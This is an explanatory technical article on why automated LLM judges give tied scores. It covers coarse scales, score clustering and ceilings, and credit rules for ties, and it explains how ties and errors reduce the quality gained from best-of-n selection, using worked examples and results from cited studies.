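# Coarse scores and ties in automated judges, and their effect on selection

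## What does an automated judge produce, and when does a tie matter?

An automated judge is a language model that rates or compares other models' answers. Developers use such judges because many requests, such as drafting a travel post or explaining an economic policy, have no single correct answer that a program could check, and because human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and the name is still used. The judge may be a general-purpose model given a prompt for the task or a model trained further for it.

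An automated judge's output is usually much coarser than the differences in quality between answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, two answers of different quality can easily both get a 4. Something other than the judge then has to break the tie, such as a coin flip or the order of the answers in a file. How much this matters depends on what the output is used for.

### What the judge returns

The simplest output is a pointwise score, a number that the judge gives to one answer seen on its own. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) print three pointwise prompts that differ only in their last line. All three tell the judge to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity. The last line asks for the word ACCEPT or REJECT, a rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or a number from 0 (unusable) to 100 (flawless). An accept/reject verdict is therefore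 a pointwise score with two levels. The score is normally the number the judge writes, but in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) also compute scores from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible number. Pointwise scoring is the natural choice when there is no second answer to compare with, a case that RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* discusses at length.

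A rubric is a list of criteria whose results the evaluator combines into one score. Suppose a rubric gives three points for accuracy, two for completeness and one for style. An answer that is accurate and well written but incomplete gets four points out of six. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), the judge makes one judgment per criterion, and these lead to a single score from 1 to 5. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge grades a student's solution against a reference answer and can give partial credit. Some authors instead use "rubric" to mean a list of descriptions, one for each possible score, from which the judge picks the best fit. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) liken this to a multiple-choice question in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They also note that rubrics are attracting attention because they help train models in fields where answers are otherwise difficult to check.

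In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers and returns a verdict on which is better. The prompt may allow only "A" or "B", or it may also allow a tie. Gondara and colleagues offer five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so many evaluators run each comparison twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. Some ties in pairwise data therefore come from this rule, because the judge picked a different winner in each order.

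A judge can also see all the candidates at once and either rank them or name only the best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has judges name the best in one of its two set-ups for groups of four answers. An evaluator can instead build a ranking from pairwise verdicts. Four answers make six pairs, and each answer's score is the average of its results over its three comparisons.

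Pairwise verdicts, scores and ranks are to some extent interchangeable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) turns all of them into preferences between two answers, using the pairwise verdict directly or comparing the answers' scores or ranks. Ties can arise in any of these formats.

### From an output to a decision

Judge outputs feed three common tasks, and each has its own rule for turning a score into a decision.

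- **Best-of-n selection:** the developer generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
- **Building preference pairs:** the developer takes two answers to the same prompt, labels the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and uses the pair for training.
- **Reporting win rates:** the evaluator compares two models' answers prompt by prompt and reports the share of comparisons that one model wins, under a stated rule for ties.

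Best-of-n selection does not change the model that wrote the answers and requires only extra computation when someone uses it. Preference pairs are used to train a model, which may be the chatbot itself or a reward model that scores the quality of an answer with a number and then guides the chatbot's training.

A more important difference is how many verdicts go into each decision. Best-of-n selection and preference pairs use the judge's output one prompt at a time, while a win rate is an average over hundreds of prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) similarly distinguishes aggregate scores, which rank systems on leaderboards, from individual verdicts, which can become training labels or evidence in a safety review. A judge can be good enough for one use but not the other.

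### What counts as a tie

Two answers to the same prompt tie when the judge gives them the same score or declares them equal. The tie rate is the share of same-prompt answer pairs that tie. A prompt has a top tie when two or more of its answers share the highest score.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection would pick the first and get 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score and the tie is broken at random, the expected quality is the average, (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4, or about 0.74. The developer would get the same expected quality by picking an answer at random without a judge. The table adds three other judges, invented for comparison, which score the same four answers on a ten-point scale.

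| Judge's scores, best answer first | Tied pairs | Top tie | Expected quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6 of 6 | four answers | 0.74 |
| 9, 7, 7, 7 | 3 of 6 | none | 0.90 |
| 8, 8, 7, 6 | 1 of 6 | two answers | 0.80 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 of 6 | none | 0.68 |

The judge in the second row ties half of all pairs and still selects perfectly, because its ties all lie below the winner. The judge in the third row ties only one pair, but it is the pair at the top, and choosing between them by coin flip loses 0.10 in quality on average. In general, a two-way tie at the top loses half the difference in quality between the two answers. If the two leading answers had been the ones worth 0.69 and 0.68, the loss would have been only 0.005. Ties are not the worst outcome, since the judge in the last row never ties but ranks the answers exactly backwards and does worse than a random draw.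 For selection, then, the tie rate is only a rough warning sign. A developer needs to know how often ties occur at the top and how far apart the tied answers are in quality. Together with the judge's outright errors, these determine its recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that it achieves.

Some ties are correct. A model can produce two identical answers, and a judge should give both the same score. Different answers can also be equally good. For example, the request "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and Malik and colleagues use it to test whether a model that scores answers avoids strong preferences among the right ones.

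Similar-sounding tie statistics can measure different things. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) first computed (N − U)/N, where N is the total number of scores and U is the number of distinct values among them. For 250 prompts with four answers each, scored on a ten-point scale that the judge uses in full, this formula gives 99% even if the judge never ties two answers to the same prompt. The paper therefore switched to counting pairs of answers to the same input, and it also reported ties between non-identical answers separately. Gondara and colleagues use the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole collection share a score. This measures how finely a format divides the collection, but it is not the tie rate as defined here, because most such pairs answer different prompts and nobody has to choose between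 them.

### How much credit a tie deserves

To test a judge, an evaluator compares its verdicts with reference labels from another measure of quality, such as human votes, checked answers or a stronger model's ratings. If each label marks one answer in a pair as better, the judge's verdict can match the label, contradict it or be a tie, and the evaluator has to decide how to score ties.

A judge gets a pair right when it scores the better answer higher, which earns one point. A tie earns nothing under strict credit, half a point under half credit, and a full point under full, or lenient, credit. If c is the share of pairs the judge gets right and t is the share it ties, its accuracy is c under strict credit, c + t/2 under half credit, and c + t under lenient credit.

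Accuracy can vary widely depending on how ties are counted, so a reader cannot interpret a reported figure without knowing the rule. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, give the hypothetical case of a judge that ties half of all pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong. Its accuracy is 40% under strict credit, 65% with half credit and 90% under lenient credit. Leaving out the ties would give 80%, since the judge is right on four in five of the pairs it decides.

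*Graph-Structured Rubrics* applies the strict rule, counting ties and invalid outputs as errors, and also reports how often the judge reached a decision and how accurate those decisions were. The strict rule is reasonable if the user needs a verdict. Wang and colleagues give ties half credit, which equals the expected accuracy if a coin flip settles every tie, as in best-of-n selection with random tie-breaking. Malik and colleagues extend this logic to groups of four answers with one correct choice, where a correct answer that shares the top score with one, two or three others earns 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25 points. Lenient credit measures only how often the judge is outright wrong. It is a poor measure of usefulness on its own, since a judge that gives every answer the same score reaches 100%. Girrbach and colleagues report both strict and lenient agreement, so the difference between them gives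 the share of ties.

### One prompt or many

Ties can do little harm when the aim is to identify the better of two models. Suppose the answers worth 0.90 and 0.70 come from models A and B, and the same difference in quality recurs on each of 1,000 prompts. The judge ties the two answers on 800 prompts, picks A on 160 and picks B on 40. With half credit for ties, A's win rate is (160 + 400) / 1,000, or 56%, which correctly ranks A above B. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so A's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

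A developer could also use the same judge to choose between the two answers on each prompt, flipping a coin when they tie. The judge would pick the better answer on 160 prompts and the coin would pick it on about 400, which is again 56%. The selected answers would have an average quality of about 0.81, compared with 0.80 for flipping a coin every time and 0.90 for perfect selection. A 56% success rate is therefore ample evidence about the models, because small advantages add up over many prompts, but it is hardly better than guessing for the choice on any one prompt. A developer who builds preference pairs is in much the same position, since each pair needs its own verdict.

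The comparison of whole models is safe only if the verdicts that remain after the ties lean towards the better model. A judge that ties everything gives a win rate of 50% however different the models are. The size of the lead is also less trustworthy than its direction. In the example, A's answer is better on every prompt, yet its win rate is 56%, or 80% if the evaluator drops the ties. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) examines in theory when judge scores can determine the order of models at all. Constant judge behaviour is enough with two score levels, but not with three or more.

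A judge's overall agreement with the reference labels can also hide the problem. Suppose the judge gives 8 to all four answers in Landesberg's example, and 3 to all four answers to a harder prompt where every true quality is close to 0.30. Its scores correlate highly with quality across the eight answers, but they don't help anyone choose among the four answers to either prompt. Landesberg therefore also reports the within-prompt correlation, the agreement that remains after subtracting each prompt's average. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) likewise separates tests of judges on individual answers from tests of how well they rank whole systems.

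## Why do judges give different answers the same score?

Ties between different answers have four main causes. Evaluators usually keep only the judge's most likely score and discard the rest of its probabilities. Judges also use few of the numbers on the scale, and good answers reach the maximum score. Finally, some answers are equally good, and only then is a tie correct. The cause matters because reading the judge's output more closely helps only when the tie hides a real preference.

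*Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on judging long research reports. One of the ten teams named ties as a major source of error for judges that give a single overall score.

### Evaluators keep only the most likely score

A language model writes one token (a word, a number or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. A judge about to write a score therefore has a probability for every number on the scale. The usual procedure keeps the most likely number and discards the probabilities.

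Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 10. For answer A, it puts a probability of 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 9. For answer B, it puts 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 7. The most likely score is 8 in both cases, so the answers tie. The mean scores differ:

- Answer A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4
- Answer B: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6

The judge's probabilities clearly favour A, but the printed scores are tied. Rounding the means to whole numbers would bring the tie back, since 8.4 and 7.6 both round to 8.

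Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that two different sets of probabilities can give the same printed score even though their means differ. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence on this from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. They had judges score every answer from 1 to 9 without explaining the score. When they used each judge's most likely score, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. In these tied pairs, the preferred answer had the higher mean score, weighted by the judge's probabilities, 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. A rate of 50% would mean that the probabilities added no information. The means therefore revealed a usable preference in many of the ties, but they still ranked the wrong answer higher in more than a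 quarter of them.

Much of the loss comes from restricting scores to whole numbers. When Wang and colleagues rounded each mean to the nearest whole number, GPT-4o still tied 16% of the pairs and Llama 26%. They also found that judges concentrate their probabilities more tightly when they write out their reasoning first, which leaves less information to recover.

### Judges use few of the available values

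A judge scoring from 1 to 10 gives fewer than ten distinct scores if it doesn't use the whole scale. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether judges do, using 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a training dataset with a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt. Twelve judges scored each answer on its own, without seeing a reference answer. The judges had roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and three were trained specifically for judging. Each judge rated each answer ten times on a scale from 1 to 5 and again on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, was 0.7, so repeated ratings could differ.

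Judges' scores varied when they rated the same answer repeatedly. For the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, a rating matched the judge's most frequent rating of that answer 70% to 80% of the time. For the least consistent, it matched 40% to 50% of the time. A single score is therefore often one of several that the judge could plausibly have given.

The ratings nevertheless stayed within a narrow band. Chosen answers often averaged above 8 on the ten-point scale. Rejected answers averaged only slightly less, between 7 and 8 with Qwen2.5 70B and Selene. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give high scores because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

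High, narrow ratings produced many ties. On the five-point scale, the judges' agreement with GPT-4's preferences ranged from 16.9% to 50.1% when ties counted as disagreement, and from 75.3% to 93.8% when they counted as agreement. The difference between the two, which is the tie rate, ranged from 42.5% to 69.0% for individual judges. The tie rate alone doesn't determine how often a judge agrees with GPT-4, as four of the judges show.

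| Judge, 1–5 scale | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |

The two Llama judges tie almost the same share of pairs, but the smaller one is wrong more than three times as often. InternLM2.5 ties the most and is right in only 55% of the pairs it decides, compared with 87% for Llama 70B. InternLM2.5's many ties may mostly reflect an inability to tell the answers apart.

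Scores cluster partly because language models produce some numbers more often than others, regardless of the answer being scored. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), five models generated random numbers within a scoring range, with no answer to score. Llama and Prometheus tended towards the highest numbers, Gemma towards both ends, and Qwen and Mistral often produced 1. These patterns changed when the prompt also described the scoring task, so a model's most frequent random number does not reliably predict its most frequent score.

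In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in actual scoring. They had GPT-5-mini score 2,284 of its own answers and changed only the numerical range. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, it gave its most common score, 4.6, to 32.9% of them.

The contrast is sharpest on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judge gave these answers an average score of 97.4% of the maximum. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave the maximum to only 3.0% of them, even when the prompt listed every permitted value. An instruction to give the maximum to fully correct or excellent answers raised that share to 24.2%. The answers were the same throughout, so the permitted values must have affected the scores.

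Ties result wherever a judge's scores cluster, which is not always at the top of the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that one judge preferred a score of 4, and that reordering or relabelling the score descriptions left most judges' overall score distributions much the same. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that judges in clinical scoring cluster towards the middle of the scale and avoid both extremes.

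How often a judge's scores tie therefore depends as much on how evenly it spreads them as on how many distinct values it uses. If 80% of scores are the same number, two scores drawn at random will match at least 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), however many other numbers the judge uses occasionally. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, but we can't tell from that count alone how often its scores tied.

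*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* describes a judge based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite that compared an image of a financial table with a model's attempt to reproduce it, then scored the attempt from 0 to 100. The judge used 12 distinct values and gave 95 or more to 80% of the attempts. A second prompt included a warning that past scores had clustered too high, an instruction to use the full range, and a request for separate percentages for content and structure. The number of distinct values rose to 20, but the share of scores at 95 or above also rose, to 89%. The tie rate among non-identical attempts hardly changed, going from 49% to 50%.

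### Good answers reach the top of the scale

On a bounded scale, two answers can both earn the highest score even if one is better. If a rubric gives the maximum of six points to any answer that is accurate, complete and well written, an excellent answer and an outstanding one both get six. They would tie even if the judge used every score on the scale equally often.

GPT-5-mini gave a score of 5 in 78.9% of the evaluations that Kim and colleagues ran on a 0-to-5 scale. Two scores drawn at random from these evaluations would both be 5 about 62% of the time. This shows how little room the scale leaves for distinguishing answers, though it is not a tie rate because the evaluations cover only one answer per prompt.

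The same judge's scores averaged 97.4% of the maximum on Arena-Hard but 70.7% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A wrong final answer on AIME is a clear reason to take off points, while Arena-Hard's open-ended requests have fewer clear failures. GPT-5-mini was also scoring its own work, which may have inflated the scores.

Whether scores cluster near the maximum depends on the judge as well as the answers, so high scores don't prove that the answers are excellent. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares judges that scored the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across much of the scale. Two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, and this clustering was stronger for the larger model.

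In the table-recognition experiment, the judges' scores can be checked against a program that compares each attempt with the correct table. The program's similarity measure runs from 0 to 1, and the first attempts at the financial tables averaged only 0.79. Later attempts were no better on average, yet the Gemini judge scored 80% of all attempts at 95 or above. Part of the gap arises because the measure is also lower for sensible tables that follow a different layout convention. But among attempts from the same collection, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 95 or above to only 49% of those it scored, GPT-5.4 to 10% and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano to 5%.

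A ceiling also differs from the clustering that Girrbach and colleagues observed. Most of their judges' scores were between 7 and 9 out of 10, so higher scores were still available. Raising the maximum would not break ties at 8 if the judge simply tends to give 8.

### Some answers are equally good

Identical answers are the clearest case for a tie, but a judge can still give them different scores. In the table-recognition experiment, a model revised each table seven times and often returned it unchanged. This produced 6,358 pairs of identical attempts at the financial tables, nearly half of all the pairs. The published figures imply that the Gemini judge tied about 84% of the identical pairs and gave the rest different scores.

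Answers can also differ in wording and still deserve a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes test pairs in which both answers have the same substance but one has citation markers, source titles or similar additions. The judge should declare a tie, and a judge that picks a winner is responding to appearance. Malik and colleagues apply a looser standard to prompts with several right answers, where the scores of equally good answers only need to be close. A scoring model does well if it puts every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers.

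People also declare ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, ties are more common between models of similar strength. Among pairs that split the non-tie votes almost evenly, the median tie rate was 21.1%. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of requests in 3,000 comparisons from the same site, now called LMArena. Ties were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. Almost any model can answer an easy question, and two correct answers to a factual question may be nearly the same. People can also declare a tie because both answers are bad.

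Correct ties nonetheless explain only a small share of the ties some judges give. Landesberg found that a GPT-5 judge tied 66.5% of pairs while the reference labels tied 16.1%, so less than a quarter of the judge's ties could have matched ties in the labels. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, the judge tied 59.8%, or about 4,190 pairs, but the reference labels differed in 3,662 of them. By that standard, only about one tie in eight was correct. The true share may be higher, because the labels are decimal numbers that can record differences too small for any user to care about.

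The table-recognition experiment avoids this objection by looking separately at pairs that clearly differ in quality. On financial tables, the Gemini judge tied 49% of all non-identical pairs and 42% of those whose measured similarity to the correct table differed by at least 0.05. On a second dataset of tables from papers, textbooks and other documents, the drop was larger, from 37.5% to 23.6%. Ties were less common among the clearly different pairs, as they should be, but still frequent.

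### Tie rates measured in 2025 and 2026

The table below lists tie rates from several experiments. The last two rows cover pairwise comparison, for contrast. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges chose the more relevant of two text passages in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared each pair of answers once, in random order, and could declare a tie.

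| Source | Judge | Scale or format | Data | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | 12 judges | 1–5 | Chosen and rejected answers, Tülu | 43–69% |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Same 12 judges | 1–10 | Same answers | 23–48% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o; Llama-3.1-8B | 1–9, most likely score | Preferred and dispreferred answers, RewardBench | 17%; 35% |
| Landesberg | GPT-5 | 0–100 | Similar answers to Chatbot Arena prompts | 66.5% |
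| *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite; GPT-5.4 nano | 0–100 | Non-identical attempts at the same financial table | 49%; 6% |
| *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* | Several models | Pairwise, both orders | Passages of differing relevance | 24% to over 45% |
| *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* | GPT-4.1 | Pairwise, one order | Single-turn Chatbot Arena requests | 4% |

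These figures can't be used to rank the judges or the scales, because the two judges were given different pairs. GPT-5's 66.5% on a 101-level scale therefore doesn't show that it discriminates less well than GPT-4o on a nine-level one. RewardBench pairs an answer already labelled better with one labelled worse. Landesberg's candidates were much more alike. Three of the four came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and two of those used the same instructions.

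The tie rate also depends on which pairs are counted. Including identical attempts raises the Gemini judge's tie rate on the financial tables from 49% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 33% to 56%. RewardBench contains only pairs with a preferred answer, while Landesberg's figure includes pairs that are tied according to the reference. The studies also obtained their scores in different ways, such as taking the most likely number or sampling one at a temperature of 0.7.

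The two pairwise rows also measure different things. The ties in the passage experiment are flipped verdicts, which became more common as the two passages grew closer in relevance. GPT-4.1's 4% means it rarely declared two answers equal, even when the human voters had.

Comparisons within one experiment are safer, such as the same 12 judges scoring the same answers on two scales. Even then, a judge with a lower tie rate isn't necessarily better. GPT-5.4 nano tied only 6% of non-identical attempts, but its scores barely correlated with the measured quality of the tables.

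## How much is lost when a judge with many ties picks the best answer?

The loss from ties is easy to calculate for an imaginary judge that makes no errors but has only two scores. Real judges also rank some answers wrongly, so the loss from ties is harder to isolate. In the largest direct test, Landesberg found that a judge with many ties achieved about a fifth of the possible gain, though questions about the data behind that figure remain unresolved.

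### A judge with two scores and no errors

Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A randomly picked answer then has an average quality of 0, while the best of four averages 1.03 and the best of 16 averages 1.77.

The judge marks each answer only as above or below the median, and it is always right. The developer picks at random among the answers marked "above", or among all of them if none are. Answers above the median average 0.80 and answers below it average −0.80. All four answers fall below the median 1 time in 16, so the expected quality of the pick is 15/16 × 0.80 − 1/16 × 0.80 = 0.70.

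Recovery expresses this gain as a share of what perfect selection would achieve:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

With four answers, recovery is 0.70 / 1.03, or 68%. With 16 answers, at least one is almost certain to be above the median, so the pick averages 0.80, but perfect selection averages 1.77, so recovery falls to 45%. Generating more answers would not help, because the judge would mark about half of them "above" and could not rank those.

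A stricter judge might mark only the top 10% of answers, which average 1.75. With 16 answers, the judge marks at least one 81% of the time. The pick averages 1.39, and recovery is 79%. With four answers, the judge marks none 66% of the time, and the developer then has to pick at random. Overall, the pick averages 0.48, and recovery is 46%.

The same calculation works for any line. If the judge marks the top share q of answers, and these average m, then the expected quality of the pick from n answers is m × (1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)). A stricter line raises m but makes it more likely that no answer clears it. That risk falls as n grows, so the best line becomes stricter, moving from about the top third for four answers to about the top 13% for 16.

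| Answers the judge marks | Tie rate | Recovery, best of 4 | Recovery, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 50% | 68% | 45% |
| Top 33% | 56% | 75% | 62% |
| Top 13% | 77% | 54% | 81% |
| Top 10% | 82% | 46% | 79% |

When picking the best of 16 answers, the judge that ties 82% of pairs does far better than the one that ties 50%. Most of the first judge's ties are between poor answers, so they don't affect which answer it picks.

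*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a similar rule for tasks with right and wrong answers. The developer submits a random answer from those the judge accepts. If the judge accepts none, the developer submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Other theoretical work leaves ties out. For example, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that scores vary continuously, so two different answers almost never get the same score.

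Landesberg shows that if there are no ties, and quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed, expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the number of answers, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 achieves half the possible gain on average. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which uses a noisy judge to choose among possible actions, derives a formula for the gain that leads to the same result.

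The rule can fail badly for coarse scores. The median judge's verdicts correlate at 0.80 with quality, yet it recovers 68% with four answers and 45% with 16. The top-10% judge has a correlation of only 0.58 but recovers 79% with 16 answers.

### Landesberg's benchmark

Landesberg tested selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. The judge, which Landesberg names as GPT-5, saw one answer at a time and gave it a whole number from 0 to 100. Landesberg then selected the highest-scoring answer for each prompt, breaking ties at random.

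The reference labels came with the dataset, which Landesberg and a co-author had built for an earlier study. Each label is a single quality score from GPT-5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025, *Causal Judge Evaluation*). The benchmark therefore measures agreement with another model's ratings rather than with human votes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all answers | 0.47 |
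| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 66.5% |
| Prompts with a top tie | 99% |
| Recovery | 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9–23.3%) |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% (95% confidence interval 30.9–32.3%) |

Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge picks the answer with the highest label. Picking at random among four answers would find the best one about 25% of the time, so the judge found it in only about seven more prompts per 100 than chance.

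The gain in quality was also small. Landesberg's other figures imply that a random pick had an average label of about 0.76, the judge's pick 0.78 and the best answer 0.85. The sample of 5,000 prompts is too large for chance to plausibly explain the weak result.

### Why the overall correlation looks better than the selection

Most of the 0.47 correlation comes from differences between prompts, which are irrelevant to choosing among the answers to one prompt. The judge may therefore be less useful for selection than a moderate correlation would suggest.

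To see this, write each score as the average for its prompt plus the answer's deviation from that average:

score = prompt average + deviation

The reference labels split in the same way. The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so the covariance between scores and labels also splits into two parts, one from the prompt averages and one from the deviations. Only the deviations affect selection, because adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer wins.

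Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. That leaves 26% and 19% for differences between answers to the same prompt. These within-prompt differences therefore contribute 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. The other 0.41 comes from the judge and the labels agreeing on which prompts received good answers.

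If the judge had instead given all four answers to each prompt their average score, every pair would tie and recovery would be zero. The published figures imply that the overall correlation would still be about 0.48, slightly higher than the judge's actual correlation.

This has happened with real scores in machine translation. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined 26 automatic measures of translation quality. One used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score. Its correlation with human ratings was zero within passages, but its overall correlation was 0.26 and it ranked 13th.

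Dilanni and Deutsch propose correlating the differences in score between translations of the same passage. This is equivalent to the within-prompt correlation when every passage has the same number of translations. Translation researchers had already distinguished pooled from grouped correlations. *Ties Matter* (2023) notes that an annual contest for translation metrics usually grouped scores by source passage but pooled them all in 2021.

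Including obviously bad answers can also make a judge look better. The dataset has a fifth answer to each prompt, written by a Llama model that was told to be unhelpful. When Landesberg included these answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers.

In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found a matching pattern in a public sample of the earlier study's data, where the judge was GPT-4.1-nano. The judge tied 86% of pairs in which both answers came from the same model with the same instructions. It tied 60% when the instructions differed, and 10% when one answer was deliberately bad. The sample had only 49 pairs, but the differences are large.

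Ties are also common outside chat. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a judge using only its most likely score gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

### Separating ties from errors

Tie-adjusted agreement is the judge's accuracy with half credit for ties. To separate ties from errors, write it as:

tie-adjusted agreement = (1 − t) × p + t/2

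Here t is the tie rate and p is the share of untied pairs that the judge orders correctly. In Landesberg's benchmark, t was 66.5% and p was 67.6%. The formula gives 0.335 × 0.676 + 0.665/2, or 55.9%, while Landesberg reports 55.2%. The difference probably arises because p leaves out pairs with equal labels, which make up 16.1% of all pairs. Counting those pairs as half right lowers the formula's result to about 55%.

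The judge was correct in about two-thirds of the comparisons where it did not give a tie, but only slightly better than chance across all comparisons, including ties.

If the judge ordered its tied pairs as accurately as the others, agreement would rise to 67.6%. For normally distributed scores and labels with no ties, that agreement would correspond to a within-prompt correlation of 0.53, and so to 53% recovery. By this rough estimate, ties account for up to 32 percentage points of the lost recovery, and wrong preferences account for the other 47.

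The true loss from ties is probably lower, because tied answers tend to be harder to tell apart. It would be close to zero if the judge could not tell which was better. That is unlikely here, since GPT-5 usually identified the better answer when Landesberg showed it two tied answers side by side.

Landesberg also compares the judge's 21% recovery with the 27% that its within-prompt correlation would predict without ties. The six-point gap does not measure the loss from ties, because ties also lower the correlation itself. The median judge, for example, makes no errors, and its correlation is 0.80 instead of 1 only because its scores are coarse.

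### Results for other judges

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts. The tie-adjusted figures below come from applying the formula to the published tie rates and agreement.

| Judge | Tie rate | Right when untied | Tie-adjusted agreement | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 70% | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
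| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60% | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57% | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54% | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Both ties and errors are needed to explain these results. Gemini tied slightly fewer pairs than Claude but recovered half as much, because more of its preferences were wrong. Claude and GPT-5.2 were almost equally accurate on untied pairs, but GPT-5.2 tied far fewer pairs and recovered 22 points more. Tie-adjusted agreement ranks all five judges in the same order as recovery does.

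GPT-5.2's lead may be partly an artefact, because the reference labels came from GPT-5 and two models from the same developer may share preferences that other judges lack. The comparison with Claude is also imperfect, because each judge's accuracy covers only the pairs it didn't rate as tied.

Landesberg also estimates how good a judge must be to reach a given recovery with four answers:

| Target recovery | Within-prompt correlation needed | Tie-adjusted agreement needed |
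|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 76% |

Landesberg suggests that selection becomes useful in practice at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The lower thresholds look too optimistic. The judge in the main benchmark exceeded both requirements for 25% recovery, with a correlation of 0.27 and tie-adjusted agreement of 55.2%, but it recovered only 21.0%. Gemini and Llama also met both requirements but fell short of 25%.

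For these five judges, assuming that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation gives a more accurate prediction, off by at most about six points. The imaginary two-score judges show that this won't hold for every pattern of ties, so a developer should still measure recovery directly.

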